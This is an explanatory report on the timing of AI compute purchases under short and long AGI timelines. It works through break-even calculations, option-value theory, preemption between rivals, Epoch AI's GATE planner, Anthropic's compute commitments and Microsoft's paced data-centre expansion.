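# Buying AI compute now or waiting for cheaper hardware under short and long AGI timelines

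## Compute purchases, hardware prices and AGI timelines

Accelerators are computer chips built for artificial intelligence (AI) work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The computing capacity they supply is called compute, and companies that develop AI need a great deal of it. Compute is the largest operating expense at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Newer accelerators do more work per dollar, so a company with a fixed budget gets more compute if it buys later, but it has less while it waits. Having less could hurt the company if AI soon becomes able to do most of the work that people do. Many in the industry call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). When to buy chips therefore depends partly on how soon the buyer expects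 AGI.

Suppose a company has $30 million, accelerators cost $30,000 each, and the same money will buy 30% more computing power in a year. The company can buy 1,000 chips today, or wait and get the equivalent of 1,300 of them but have none until then. In an ordinary year, waiting costs the company whatever 1,000 chips would have earned, and the extra computing power may later make up for that. If AGI arrives during the year and the earnings of every working chip multiply, the company misses the windfall and then has to compete for new chips with everyone else who waited.

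### Who owns accelerators and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's AI chips. Because these differ a good deal in speed, Epoch AI adds them up in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses chip specifications, but real performance depends on the job.

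In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, an H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about a thousand trillion operations a second. Over a year, that comes to roughly a million trillion operations per dollar of purchase price. Price-performance, the computing speed per dollar of purchase price, improves while a buyer waits. The buyer of a large installation must also pay for cooling, power equipment, fast connections between chips, electricity and staff.

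Epoch AI estimated that the five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its stock was TPUs it had designed itself. Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", are newer and smaller than the hyperscalers and mainly rent out accelerators for AI. CoreWeave is the largest, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

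OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both estimates could be off by several hundred thousand in either direction. Measured by electrical power, OpenAI's fleet had been tripling every year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can use chips that their parent companies own, but they share them with cloud customers, advertising systems and other products.

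Some companies are on both sides of the market. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave despite owning an enormous fleet, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI, owns large data centres and rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. So the cloud company that buys a chip and the lab that decides how much capacity to reserve often both face the question of timing. Their decisions are linked because the lab's promise to pay helps the owner borrow money for the building and hardware.

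### Purchases, multi-year contracts and on-demand rental

A company that buys an accelerator pays up front and keeps it for its useful life, the years in which the chip earns more than it costs to run. The owner loses if better chips quickly make the old one uncompetitive, and gains if compute becomes scarce.

Under a multi-year contract, a customer reserves capacity that somebody else owns. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute this way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. More is known about Anthropic's arrangements because in October 2026 it published an S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic must pay for much of its reserved capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave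 with little or no notice. Forlini found that Anthropic has also signed five-year leases with rent payments of $125.2 billion. A lab that leases chips for five years takes on much of an owner's risk, because it keeps paying for the same hardware while newer chips come out.

Some long contracts are less binding. SpaceX's S-1, as highlighted by Willison (2026), describes a May 2026 agreement under which Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. Either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment at any time is closer to $4 billion. But SpaceX can also give notice, and Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

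On-demand rental requires the least commitment, since the customer pays by the hour and stops when the work is done. The hourly price of an accelerator depends on current supply and demand. It can rise even in a year when price-performance improves, so a company that plans to wait and rent if necessary may have to pay more. Short-term contracts require more commitment than hourly rental but less than multi-year reservations, and they also cost more than those reservations. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at a higher cost than its long-term capacity. It uses such deals when demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved.

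### Better chips, better software and cheaper capabilities

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean that chips deliver more operations per dollar, that better software lets an AI system reach a given standard with fewer operations, or that the price of a given capability, such as recognising objects in photographs with a certain accuracy, is falling because of both.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, wrote this down as a conversion in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, at a rate that depends on hardware price-performance:

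b = f_h(i)

The budget then yields a model with performance *p*, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is their term for the quality of the software:

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

An improvement in either function gives more performance for the same money. Someone who looks only at the final price cannot tell which one changed.

The paper's main example is an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200-fold. The paper also cites estimates that the price-performance of accelerators doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, the hardware rate gives a factor of 4 and the software rate a factor of about 40. Together they give a factor of about 160, reasonably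 close to the actual fall. The comparison is rough because both rates come from longer periods than those four years, but most of the saving evidently came from software.

For a buyer of chips this matters because software progress does not require new chips. Epoch AI built the point into GATE. The model tracks "effective compute", the physical stock of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. In simplified form, the stock changes over time as follows:

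change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − δ × C + I × H × S

*C* is effective compute, *S* is software efficiency, *δ* is the rate at which hardware loses value through failure and obsolescence, *I* is spending on new chips, and *H* is the computing power per dollar of new chips. Growth in *S* multiplies all of *C*, including the compute from chips that have been running for years. *H* multiplies only *I*, so a better chip adds to the stock only when somebody buys it. Epoch AI writes that hardware improvements "only apply to new flows of compute".

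Suppose that, ignoring wear, software doubles the useful output of every chip over the coming year. If the company with $30 million buys now, its 1,000 chips will do the work of 2,000 by the end of the year, while if it waits, its 1,300 chip-equivalents will do the work of 2,600. The advantage of waiting is 30%, the same as it would be without software progress. A manager who sees the price of some AI capability fall by 90% in a year and concludes that chips bought today will soon be nearly worthless has confused software progress with falling hardware prices.

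The division is less clean in practice than in the equation. Some of the largest hardware gains came from chips that work with shorter, less precise numbers, which Pilz and colleagues noted raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten. Software written for those number formats does little for older chips that don't support them. Software progress can also change how much revenue a chip brings in. Each chip produces more, but so do competitors' chips, so the price of the output may fall. Whether the owner earns more depends on how much demand for AI grows as it gets cheaper.

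### AGI and timelines

AGI has no generally accepted definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In GATE, the share of labour tasks that AI can perform rises gradually with effective compute, until AI can perform every economically relevant task. AGI does not arrive on a single day in that model, so any arrival date is a simplification. A date is still useful to a buyer, who mainly needs to know when an accelerator will begin to earn far more than it does now. That could happen before or after any company declares that it has built AGI.

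A person with short timelines expects AGI within a few years, and a person with long timelines expects it to take a decade or more. Each view is a spread of probabilities. A median of three years can represent short timelines, and a median of ten years can represent long ones. A three-year median means a 50% chance that AGI takes longer than three years, and a ten-year median still leaves some chance that it arrives next year. A decision about this year's budget depends on the yearly arrival chance, which is the probability that AGI arrives in the coming year given that it has not arrived yet.

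Front-loading means ordering or building capacity earlier than present demand requires. One reason to do it is short timelines, and another is lead time, the time between committing to capacity and being able to use it. If a data centre takes years to build, a company must order ahead of demand even if it expects only steady growth. But a large order is not front-loading if the buyer is already short of compute, and Anthropic said in its S-1 that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute.

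### Orders, deliveries and payments

Because of lead times, "buying in 2026" can refer to several different events. A lab may sign a contract in 2026, receive working capacity in 2028 and pay for it until 2033. Even for chips that already exist, the sale and first use can fall on different dates. Epoch AI bases its ownership figures mainly on chip makers' reported revenue, and chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The finished servers then have to reach the data centre, and Epoch AI estimates that installation can take further weeks or months. Some of the chips in one year's sales figures are therefore not in use until the next.

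Payments for compute can fall due long after a company commits to them, as Anthropic's commitments show. By November 2026 it had promised $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. About half of the total falls due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, but it pays only as they deliver that capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or open to termination. Such a total is therefore a poor measure of how many chips a company is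 buying this year.

A company can order data centre capacity early and choose its chips later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes an approach that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, in which the company commits to data centre space early and puts off the larger spending on accelerators until the space is nearly ready. A building can then take whichever chips are on sale when it opens. Some of the power and facility contracts run for 20 years and some of the chip leases for five, so one site may hold several generations of hardware in turn. This approach lets a company secure land and electricity early, since they involve long delays and do not improve with waiting, and still buy chips late enough to benefit from most of the progress in hardware.

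## How to calculate whether to buy now or wait

### When a fixed job is worth delaying

The simplest case is a scientist with one large calculation to run and the money for one computer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking note from 1999, worked out how long such a scientist should wait before buying. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose the job would take *N* months on a computer bought today. If the scientist waits *s* months first, the new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the job finishes after

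T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months, counted from today. Every month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the second term, at first by N × (ln 2)/18 months. Waiting brings the finish forward only if that saving is more than one month, which means

N > 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

If a job would take less than a certain threshold time on today's hardware, it finishes earliest when started now. When price-performance improves at a steady rate, the threshold is its doubling time divided by ln 2 (about 0.69). If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the threshold is about 29 months.

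For a longer job, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months. The job then takes 26 months on the new machine, however long it would have taken on the old one. For a job of 41.2 months, the best wait is a year, and the scientist finishes 3.25 months sooner than by starting right away. For a five-year job, the best wait is almost 22 months, and the scientist finishes about a year sooner.

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, reached the same rule by imagining a race between a research group that starts now and one that waits for a faster computer. The group that starts first wins if its calculation takes less than 2.17 years, or 26 months. Frenkel assumed that the early group never upgrades its computer, whereas an AI company can add newer chips as it goes. He also pointed out that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If progress stalls during the wait, the group that waited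 has lost time.

Training a large AI model resembles such a job, except that software improves too. *GATE* starts from growth rates of 27.5% a year for hardware price-performance and 70% a year for software efficiency. A training run that keeps its original chips and algorithms misses both kinds of progress, so the threshold falls to 1/(0.275 + 0.70) years, or about 12 months. But software progress is a reason to delay only the run, because the company can buy the chips now and use them for something else until the algorithms are better.

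The rule does not fit a company that earns money from its chips every year. The scientist gets nothing until the job is done and needs nothing from the computer afterwards, so only the finishing date matters. A cloud company that waits a year loses that year's revenue, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the company waits a year and gets chips that are 49% faster for the same money. Its total output catches up with that of a company that bought at once only about three years after the early purchase, since 1.49 × (t − 1) = t when t is about 3. The early buyer also receives revenue sooner and may have sold its output at higher prices.

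### The break-even first-year value

A company with continuing revenue can decide by comparing what a chip would earn in the coming year with what the company would save by buying it a year later. The following example is original to this report, and its earnings figures are assumptions, not estimates.

A chip costs $100. Price-performance grows 49% a year, a recent estimate for AI chips, and the interest rate is 10%. In a year the company can match today's chip for $100/1.49, or $67. To have $67 in a year it needs to set aside $61 now. Buying today therefore costs $39 more than arranging to have the same computing power in a year. This is the break-even first-year value: what the chip must earn in its first year, net of running costs, for buying now to beat buying a year later. In general,

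V* = P × [1 − 1 / ((1 + g) × (1 + r))]

where *P* is today's price, *g* is the yearly growth in price-performance and *r* is the interest rate. About $33 of the $39 comes from better chips and $6 from interest.

The formula counts the year's earnings in today's money. If they all arrived at the end of the year, the chip would have to earn about $43. The formula also treats a year-old chip as equal to a new one of the same speed, although chips wear out. *GATE* assumes that 30% of the world's computing stock is lost each year, a figure based on the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. If 30% of a company's chips fail in the first year, 70% of the capacity remains, and the break-even value rises to 100 − 0.7 × 61, or $57 per chip. With a 10% loss, it is $45. Replacement GPUs installed in Titan in 2017 lasted longer, so 30% may be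 too high for a well-run modern fleet.

*g* depends on the price the company will actually pay. If a shortage keeps the price of computing power unchanged for a year, *g* is zero and the break-even value falls to $9, which is only the interest.

### Adding the chance of AGI

Ordinary use value is what a chip earns in a year in which AGI does not arrive. Let it be $30 in the example, which is less than $39, so a company that gives AGI no chance of arriving next year should wait. Now suppose that the chip would earn $150 in the year when AGI arrives, and call the yearly arrival chance *p*. The chip's expected first-year value is

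30 × (1 − p) + 150 × p = 30 + 120p

Buying now pays if this exceeds $39, which requires *p* to be above 9/120, or 7.5%. For other figures, *p* must exceed the gap between the break-even value and the value of ordinary use, divided by the extra amount the chip would earn in the year AGI arrives.

To compare this with short and long timelines, one has to turn a median into a yearly chance. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that AGI has still not arrived after *n* years is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to one half gives

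p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

A median AGI timeline of three years implies about a 21% chance of AGI each year, and a median of ten years implies about 7%. With the three-year median, $100 of chips has an expected first-year value of $55, and a company that waits gives up about $16. With the ten-year median, the expected value is $38, and a company that buys now loses about $1. Long timelines therefore favour waiting in this example, but by so little that a small change in the inputs could reverse the result.

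A three-year median is well within the range of industry views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that some leaders of frontier labs expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. It also finds that forecasts from several independent methods have moved earlier, although reasonable experts still disagree.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

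| Change to the example | Break-even first-year value | Yearly arrival chance needed to buy now |
|---|---|---|
| None | $39 | 7.5% |
| Price-performance grows 27.5% a year | $29 | None |
| Price-performance grows 70% a year | $47 | 14% |
| Price-performance doubles in a year | $55 | 20% |
| Interest rate of 5% | $36 | 5% |
| Interest rate of 20% | $44 | 12% |
| Ordinary use value of $20 | $39 | 15% |
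| Ordinary use value of $35 | $39 | 3.5% |
| Chip earns $60 when AGI arrives | $39 | 30% |
| Chip earns $300 when AGI arrives | $39 | 3% |
| 10% of chips fail in the first year | $45 | 13% |
| 30% of chips fail in the first year | $57 | 23% |

The least certain input is what a chip would earn when AGI arrives. If earnings only double, to $60, even a company whose median forecast for AGI is three years away should wait. A chip's earnings in an ordinary year are easier to check because companies can observe rental prices and their own revenue. A company that expects those earnings to be $40 rather than $30 should buy now, whatever it thinks about AGI.

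A constant yearly chance is a strong assumption. Someone might put the probability of arrival at 5% in the first year, 15% in the second and 30% in the third. These add up to 50%, so the median is three years, but the chance for the coming year is only 5%, and this person should wait. If AGI has not arrived a year later, the chance for the next year will be 15/95, or about 16%, which is high enough to justify buying.

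### When the arrival date is known

Suppose a company is certain that AGI will arrive in exactly three years. If suppliers can deliver any quantity at the expected price, the company should buy just before that date, even though its timelines are short.

The price of matching today's $100 chip falls to $67 after one year, $45 after two and $30 after three. At 10% interest, the company needs to set aside only $23 now to buy the equivalent of that chip after three years. But a chip bought today would earn money in the meantime. Suppose that each year it earns 30% of what it would cost to match at the start of that year. Its earnings then fall in step with the price of new chips, as they might if owners of newer chips undercut owners of older ones. It earns about $30, $20 and $14 in the three years, which is worth $59 today. The net cost of buying now is therefore $41, compared with $23 for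 waiting, and both plans provide the same capacity when AGI arrives.

The best time to buy depends on the assumption about earnings. If the chip kept earning $30 a year while new chips became cheaper, the best plan would be to wait one year and then buy. An equivalent chip would then cost $67 and need to earn only $26 over the following year to cover the cost of owning it, so $30 would be more than enough. Buying at the last moment is cheapest only if chips earn less before AGI than they cost to own.

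When AGI's arrival date is uncertain, the company buys early because AGI might arrive while it has no chips. A company that knows the date doesn't run that risk. The company should therefore buy earlier if there is a high chance that AGI will arrive during the period when it would otherwise have no capacity. A confident forecast of AGI in 2029 is not by itself a reason to buy in 2026.

The known-date result does not hold if the date of AGI depends on chip purchases. AI developers use chips to run experiments and train models, so the date depends partly on how much compute they have. In *GATE*, AI can do every task only after a training run of about 10^36.5 effective operations, about 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025. If every developer waited until the third year to buy, AGI would not arrive on schedule. A company that only rents out chips can leave this problem to its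 customers, but a lab that wants to build AGI itself needs much of the compute before AGI arrives.

Lead times also limit how long a company can wait to buy. If a data centre takes two years to get running, a company that expects AGI in three years must commit within one year. If the date is uncertain, an order placed today with a two-year lead time protects the company against AGI arriving in the third year, but doesn't help if it runs short of compute next year. The assumption of unlimited supply leaves out a similar delay earlier in the supply chain, the time it takes to build chip factories. *GATE* cites a survey of 635 factory projects in which construction to production took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region.

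Prices may also rise as the date approaches, because every company that makes this calculation will want to buy at the same time. The late plan loses its advantage if chips then cost about 80% more than the trend suggests. *GATE* includes a formula for how much costs rise when the whole economy expands its computing stock quickly. With the default values, expanding the stock at a yearly rate of 25% costs about twice as much per unit as expanding it very slowly. At 50% it costs nearly four times as much, and at 100% ten times. The formula's exponent is the modellers' rough judgement, but a rush would clearly cost more than the late buyer's plan allows for.

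Higher prices after AGI also strengthen the case for buying early when the arrival date is uncertain. The earlier calculation assumed that a company that waited could still buy for $67 after AGI arrived. If AGI doubled that price, the yearly chance of AGI that justifies buying now would fall from 7.5% to about 5%, so a company whose median AGI forecast is ten years away should also buy now.

### Irreversible spending and the value of waiting

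The calculation so far assumes that the company will still want the chips in a year, but demand may fall by then, and a company that has already bought cannot undo the purchase. Economists treat the freedom to decide later as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and count losing it as part of the cost of investing now.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price has risen. That plan is worth $386 today, even though the firm gives up the first year's revenue and has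 a 50% chance of never building. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than $642. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit expanded this approach into a book in 1994.

The result holds only if the firm can postpone the investment and cannot get its money back later. Chips partly meet the second condition. An owner can sell them, but Pindyck noted that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. If demand for AI falls across the industry, many owners will be trying to sell at once.

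To include this risk in the chip example, suppose there is a 20% chance that demand collapses during the year, and that a collapse would cut the value of a year-old chip from $67 to $27. A company that waited would avoid the $40 loss, because it could buy at the lower price or not at all. The risk therefore adds about $7 in today's money to the expected cost of buying now. This raises the break-even value to $46 and the required yearly arrival chance to about 14%. A company that borrowed heavily for its chips has more to lose, since it might not survive the collapse.

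The best-known general result comes from McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. They found that for reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits of an irreversible project are twice its cost. The usual rule of investing as soon as benefits exceed costs would have the firm act much too early. For an option that never expires, the firm should invest when the benefits reach β/(β − 1) times the cost, where β is the solution greater than 1 to

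½σ² × β × (β − 1) + αβ = r

Here σ² measures how much the value of the benefits varies from year to year, α is their expected growth and *r* is the interest rate. If σ² and *r* are both 0.02 and α is zero, then β is 2 and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. More variable benefits raise this threshold. AI compute has a more uncertain future value than almost any other good, which by itself favors waiting.

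The same theory also shows when patience stops paying. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in a working paper with the same title, considered an opportunity that might suddenly become worthless, for example because another innovator brings out a better product. They proved that a yearly chance of such an event has the same effect as an equal increase in the interest rate. In this model a higher rate encourages early investment, because it reduces the present value of gains from investing later. (In the chip example a higher rate encourages waiting, because the company earns interest on the money it has not yet spent.)

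Suppose a lab assumes that a rival will reach AGI first, and that its own opportunity will then disappear. With the figures above, a 7% yearly chance of AGI lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to about 1.4 times, and a 21% chance lowers it to about 1.2 times. Even under long timelines, then, the risk removes more than half of the margin above cost that the lab would otherwise require. The lab must also account for this risk when it estimates the benefits, because a rival could still overtake it after it has invested.

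### How a race brings purchases forward

The risk of losing an opportunity to a rival depends on what the rival decides, and the rival is making the same calculation. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) described this problem for firms choosing when to adopt a cost-reducing innovation. A firm that waits gives up profits but may pay less for the technology, and a firm that adopts before its rival can make large profits at the rival's expense.

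Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed what happens when each firm can try to adopt a new technology before the other. They showed that with two firms, the threat of pre-emption leaves the first adopter with the same profit as the second.

In the known-date example, the cheapest time to buy is the end of year three. Buying at the end of year two costs about $3 more per chip in today's money, buying at the end of year one costs $9 more, and buying today costs $18 more. Suppose two companies are competing, and the first to get its chips gains an advantage worth $9 per chip, perhaps because it signs up customers who then stay. If one plans to buy at the end of year three, its rival can win the advantage by buying slightly earlier, which gives the other a reason to buy earlier still. This continues back to about the end of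 year one, where the extra cost equals the advantage. If being first is worth more than $18 per chip, one of them buys today. Competition can move the purchase earlier in this way even if neither company changes its view of when AGI will arrive.

But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can adopt late if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, and that this is better for them jointly. The gain is likely to be small when a rival can respond quickly, because a head start of a few weeks wins few customers. Long lead times make the gain larger, because a lab that secures scarce chips and electricity may stay ahead for a year or more while its rival waits for delivery. The theory does not require the lead to be permanent. The equal-profit result for two firms does not extend to markets with several, so we cannot use the theory to calculate exactly how much earlier competition makes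 today's AI companies buy. More generally, Pindyck argued that irreversibility matters less for the decision when delay is costly or when the firm can delay only briefly.

### What the planner in GATE invests

*GATE* applies the timing question to the whole world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, AI hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner tries to maximize the present value of people's well-being from consumption, discounting the future at 5% a year. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much compute AI needs to take over each task.

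Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24% of world output. The model starts from actual compute spending of about $200 billion a year. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* gave a similar result for the default settings, with 20% of world output going to AI development immediately. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value.

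The planner knows the future, like the company with the known date, but invests immediately. One reason is that AGI in *GATE* has no fixed date, and more compute brings automation forward. The potential gain is very large, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to Potlogea and Ho. Prices also do not fall on their own, because hardware improves only as fast as research spending allows. A planner who merely waited for better chips would get fewer improvements. Finally, rapid expansion is expensive, so building everything at the last moment would cost more.

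The planner's early spending can make sense even if AGI is not very close. According to *GATE*, even under conservative assumptions, the economy can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Expecting AGI in ten or fifteen years could therefore justify investing heavily now, if the investment helps bring AGI about and the investor receives the benefits.

Epoch AI's researchers tested whether the result would hold under less favourable assumptions. In one variant, the planner underestimates the return on research by a factor of ten, much as private firms ignore benefits that go to others. According to Potlogea and Ho, this hardly changed first-year investment. When they then added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, first-year investment fell from 24% to around 15% of output. Doubt about whether the spending will pay off therefore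 reduces early investment, consistent with option theory, but still leaves it far above anything seen in practice.

These figures are unreliable as advice to a company. The planner receives every benefit of AI, whereas a chip owner receives only what customers pay. The model has no competing firms, market prices, wages or interest rates. According to an outside review published by Epoch AI, the paper does not present the planner's choice as an approximation of what a market would do. The default run also predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely.

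They could not fully explain why real investors spend so much less than the planner. Their possible reasons included future regulation, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and heavy taxes on unusually high profits from AI, which would directly reduce the $150 in the chip example. They also allowed that the model might be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even so, they took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is so large that the exact percentages are hard to take seriously. The more useful result is that when compute itself speeds up AI, the best plan includes spending well ahead of revenue.

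### Customers who wait for better AI

Chip owners depend on businesses that use AI, and those businesses must also decide when to deploy it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, modelled a firm that can fully deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or do nothing for a year. Full deployment earns money immediately but has a cost the firm cannot recover. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it teaches the firm how to use AI and lets it deploy later or give up.

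The result depends largely on how much an installed system benefits from later progress. If AI's usefulness improves from *m* to *M* over the year, the installed system reaches

m + u × (M − m)

where *u* is between 0 and 1. A firm that can easily swap in a new model has a high *u*, and one that has built its procedures around a particular model has a low one. When *u* is low, faster expected progress can make the firm less inclined to deploy now, because next year's system will be much better and today's will not keep up. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, with *u* at 0.2, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. Raising *u* to 0.8 lifts immediate deployment to 0.358 and leaves the other two unchanged. The units are arbitrary, and Tewari chose the inputs to illustrate the possibilities, not to match real firms.

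Greater uncertainty about progress makes waiting and piloting more valuable, since the firm can still decline to deploy if AI improves less than hoped. That uncertainty does not change the value of deploying immediately, which in this model depends only on average progress. Competition favours deploying earlier if the firm would lose customers by delaying. Tewari treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay and does not model how rivals respond to one another. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments affected by the subject.

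In the model, a company can also spend a little now to learn or to keep its place, and postpone buying the part that will become outdated. Anthropic does this when it reserves data centre space before choosing its chips. An installed chip has a *u* between 0 and 1 because it benefits from software progress but not hardware progress.

If many cautious businesses run pilots for a year or two before committing, ordinary use value will be lower in the meantime, because pilots use less compute than full deployment. Expectations of rapid AI progress could thus reduce a chip's earnings in ordinary years while raising the chance of a windfall. If ordinary use value in the chip example fell from $30 to $20, the company would need a yearly arrival chance of about 15%, roughly twice as high as before, to justify buying now.

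## The case for spreading purchases over time

A company can buy some of its chips every year instead of buying them all now or none until next year. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, defended this policy in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Microsoft had held back several gigawatts of planned data centres over the previous year. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and a second interviewer, thought it had handed a large business to its rivals.

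### Nadella's argument for building in steps

Nadella prefers "scaling in time as opposed to scale once and then be stuck with it", because each new generation of Nvidia hardware changes how much power a rack of servers uses, and therefore the cooling it needs. A data centre designed for the GB200, which Microsoft was installing in 2025, may not suit the later Vera Rubin Ultra.

Nvidia had also begun to release new generations faster. The interviewers said that equipment that loses its value in five or six years makes up 75% of a data centre's total cost. Nadella did not want to be "stuck for four or five years of depreciation on one generation". People in the industry dispute how long a chip stays worth running, but his argument depends only on newer chips being much better. On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, he described the alternative of buying chips each year and continually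 modernising the fleet. After five years the company owns a mix of generations, so it never has to replace everything at once.

Suppose two companies each have $500 million for chips. One spends it all at the start of the first year, and the other spends $100 million at the start of each of five years. Price-performance grows 49% a year, as in the earlier example. One unit in the table is the computing power that $100 million buys in the first year, and the figures leave out interest and chip failures.

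| Year | Capacity after buying everything at once | Capacity after buying every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.9 |

Over the five years, the steady buyer gets about 17% more total computing and finishes with 2.6 times the capacity, but most of its computing comes late in the period.

The early buyer has a large lead only in the first two years. The chance that AGI arrives in that period is 37% with a median AGI timeline of three years and 13% with a median of ten. Spreading purchases therefore suits a company with long timelines. Nadella said on the October call that he did not expect AGI, as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI defines it, any time soon.

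A company with short timelines might still spread its purchases if it is unsure which model designs will win. Nadella warned against building for a single design, because one breakthrough could make the whole network layout useless. His example was mixture-of-experts, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, which changes the traffic between chips. If a similar breakthrough at the start of year three halved the usefulness of all earlier hardware, the company that bought everything at once would fall from 5 units to 2.5. The steady buyer would have about 3.5, because it buys that year's chips after the breakthrough. If AGI depends on the new design and arrives that year, the steady buyer would be better prepared.

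Nadella relies on flexibility as much as timing to protect against this risk. He wants a "fungible" fleet that can train or serve models of any design for any customer. A company with such a fleet loses less when a new design appears, so it has less reason to buy slowly.

Spreading purchases also lets a buyer stop partway. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the company's July 2026 earnings call that chips have relatively short lead times and are the largest part of its spending. If demand fell, Microsoft could slow its chip purchases.

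A company that spreads its purchases over time may still buy a lot of compute. Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella what a hyperscaler should do if it expects AI to reach in 2040 the capabilities that others expect in three years. Nadella said he would treat compute for research as a research expense and increase it steadily, perhaps tenfold every 16 months or two years. He would base all other purchases on customer demand, and said a company may build ahead of that demand only if it has a realistic forecast of it.

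### What Microsoft paused

Microsoft expanded faster than anyone else after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Dylan Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) estimated in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* that Microsoft took more than 60% of all newly leased, ready-to-use data centre capacity from early 2023 to mid-2024. Microsoft then stopped signing new leases.

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data center leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. Microsoft was also moving some planned international spending to the United States, according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025). In March the analysts raised their count to 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe. Google and Meta had taken over some of that capacity, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data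 center projects, says TD Cowen*.

The 2 gigawatts consisted of non-binding letters of intent, according to Dylan Patel and colleagues. Microsoft kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. Patel and colleagues considered it more important that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction, which was due to open in 2025 and 2026. These sites had secured energy and permits, but Microsoft stopped putting up the buildings and delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

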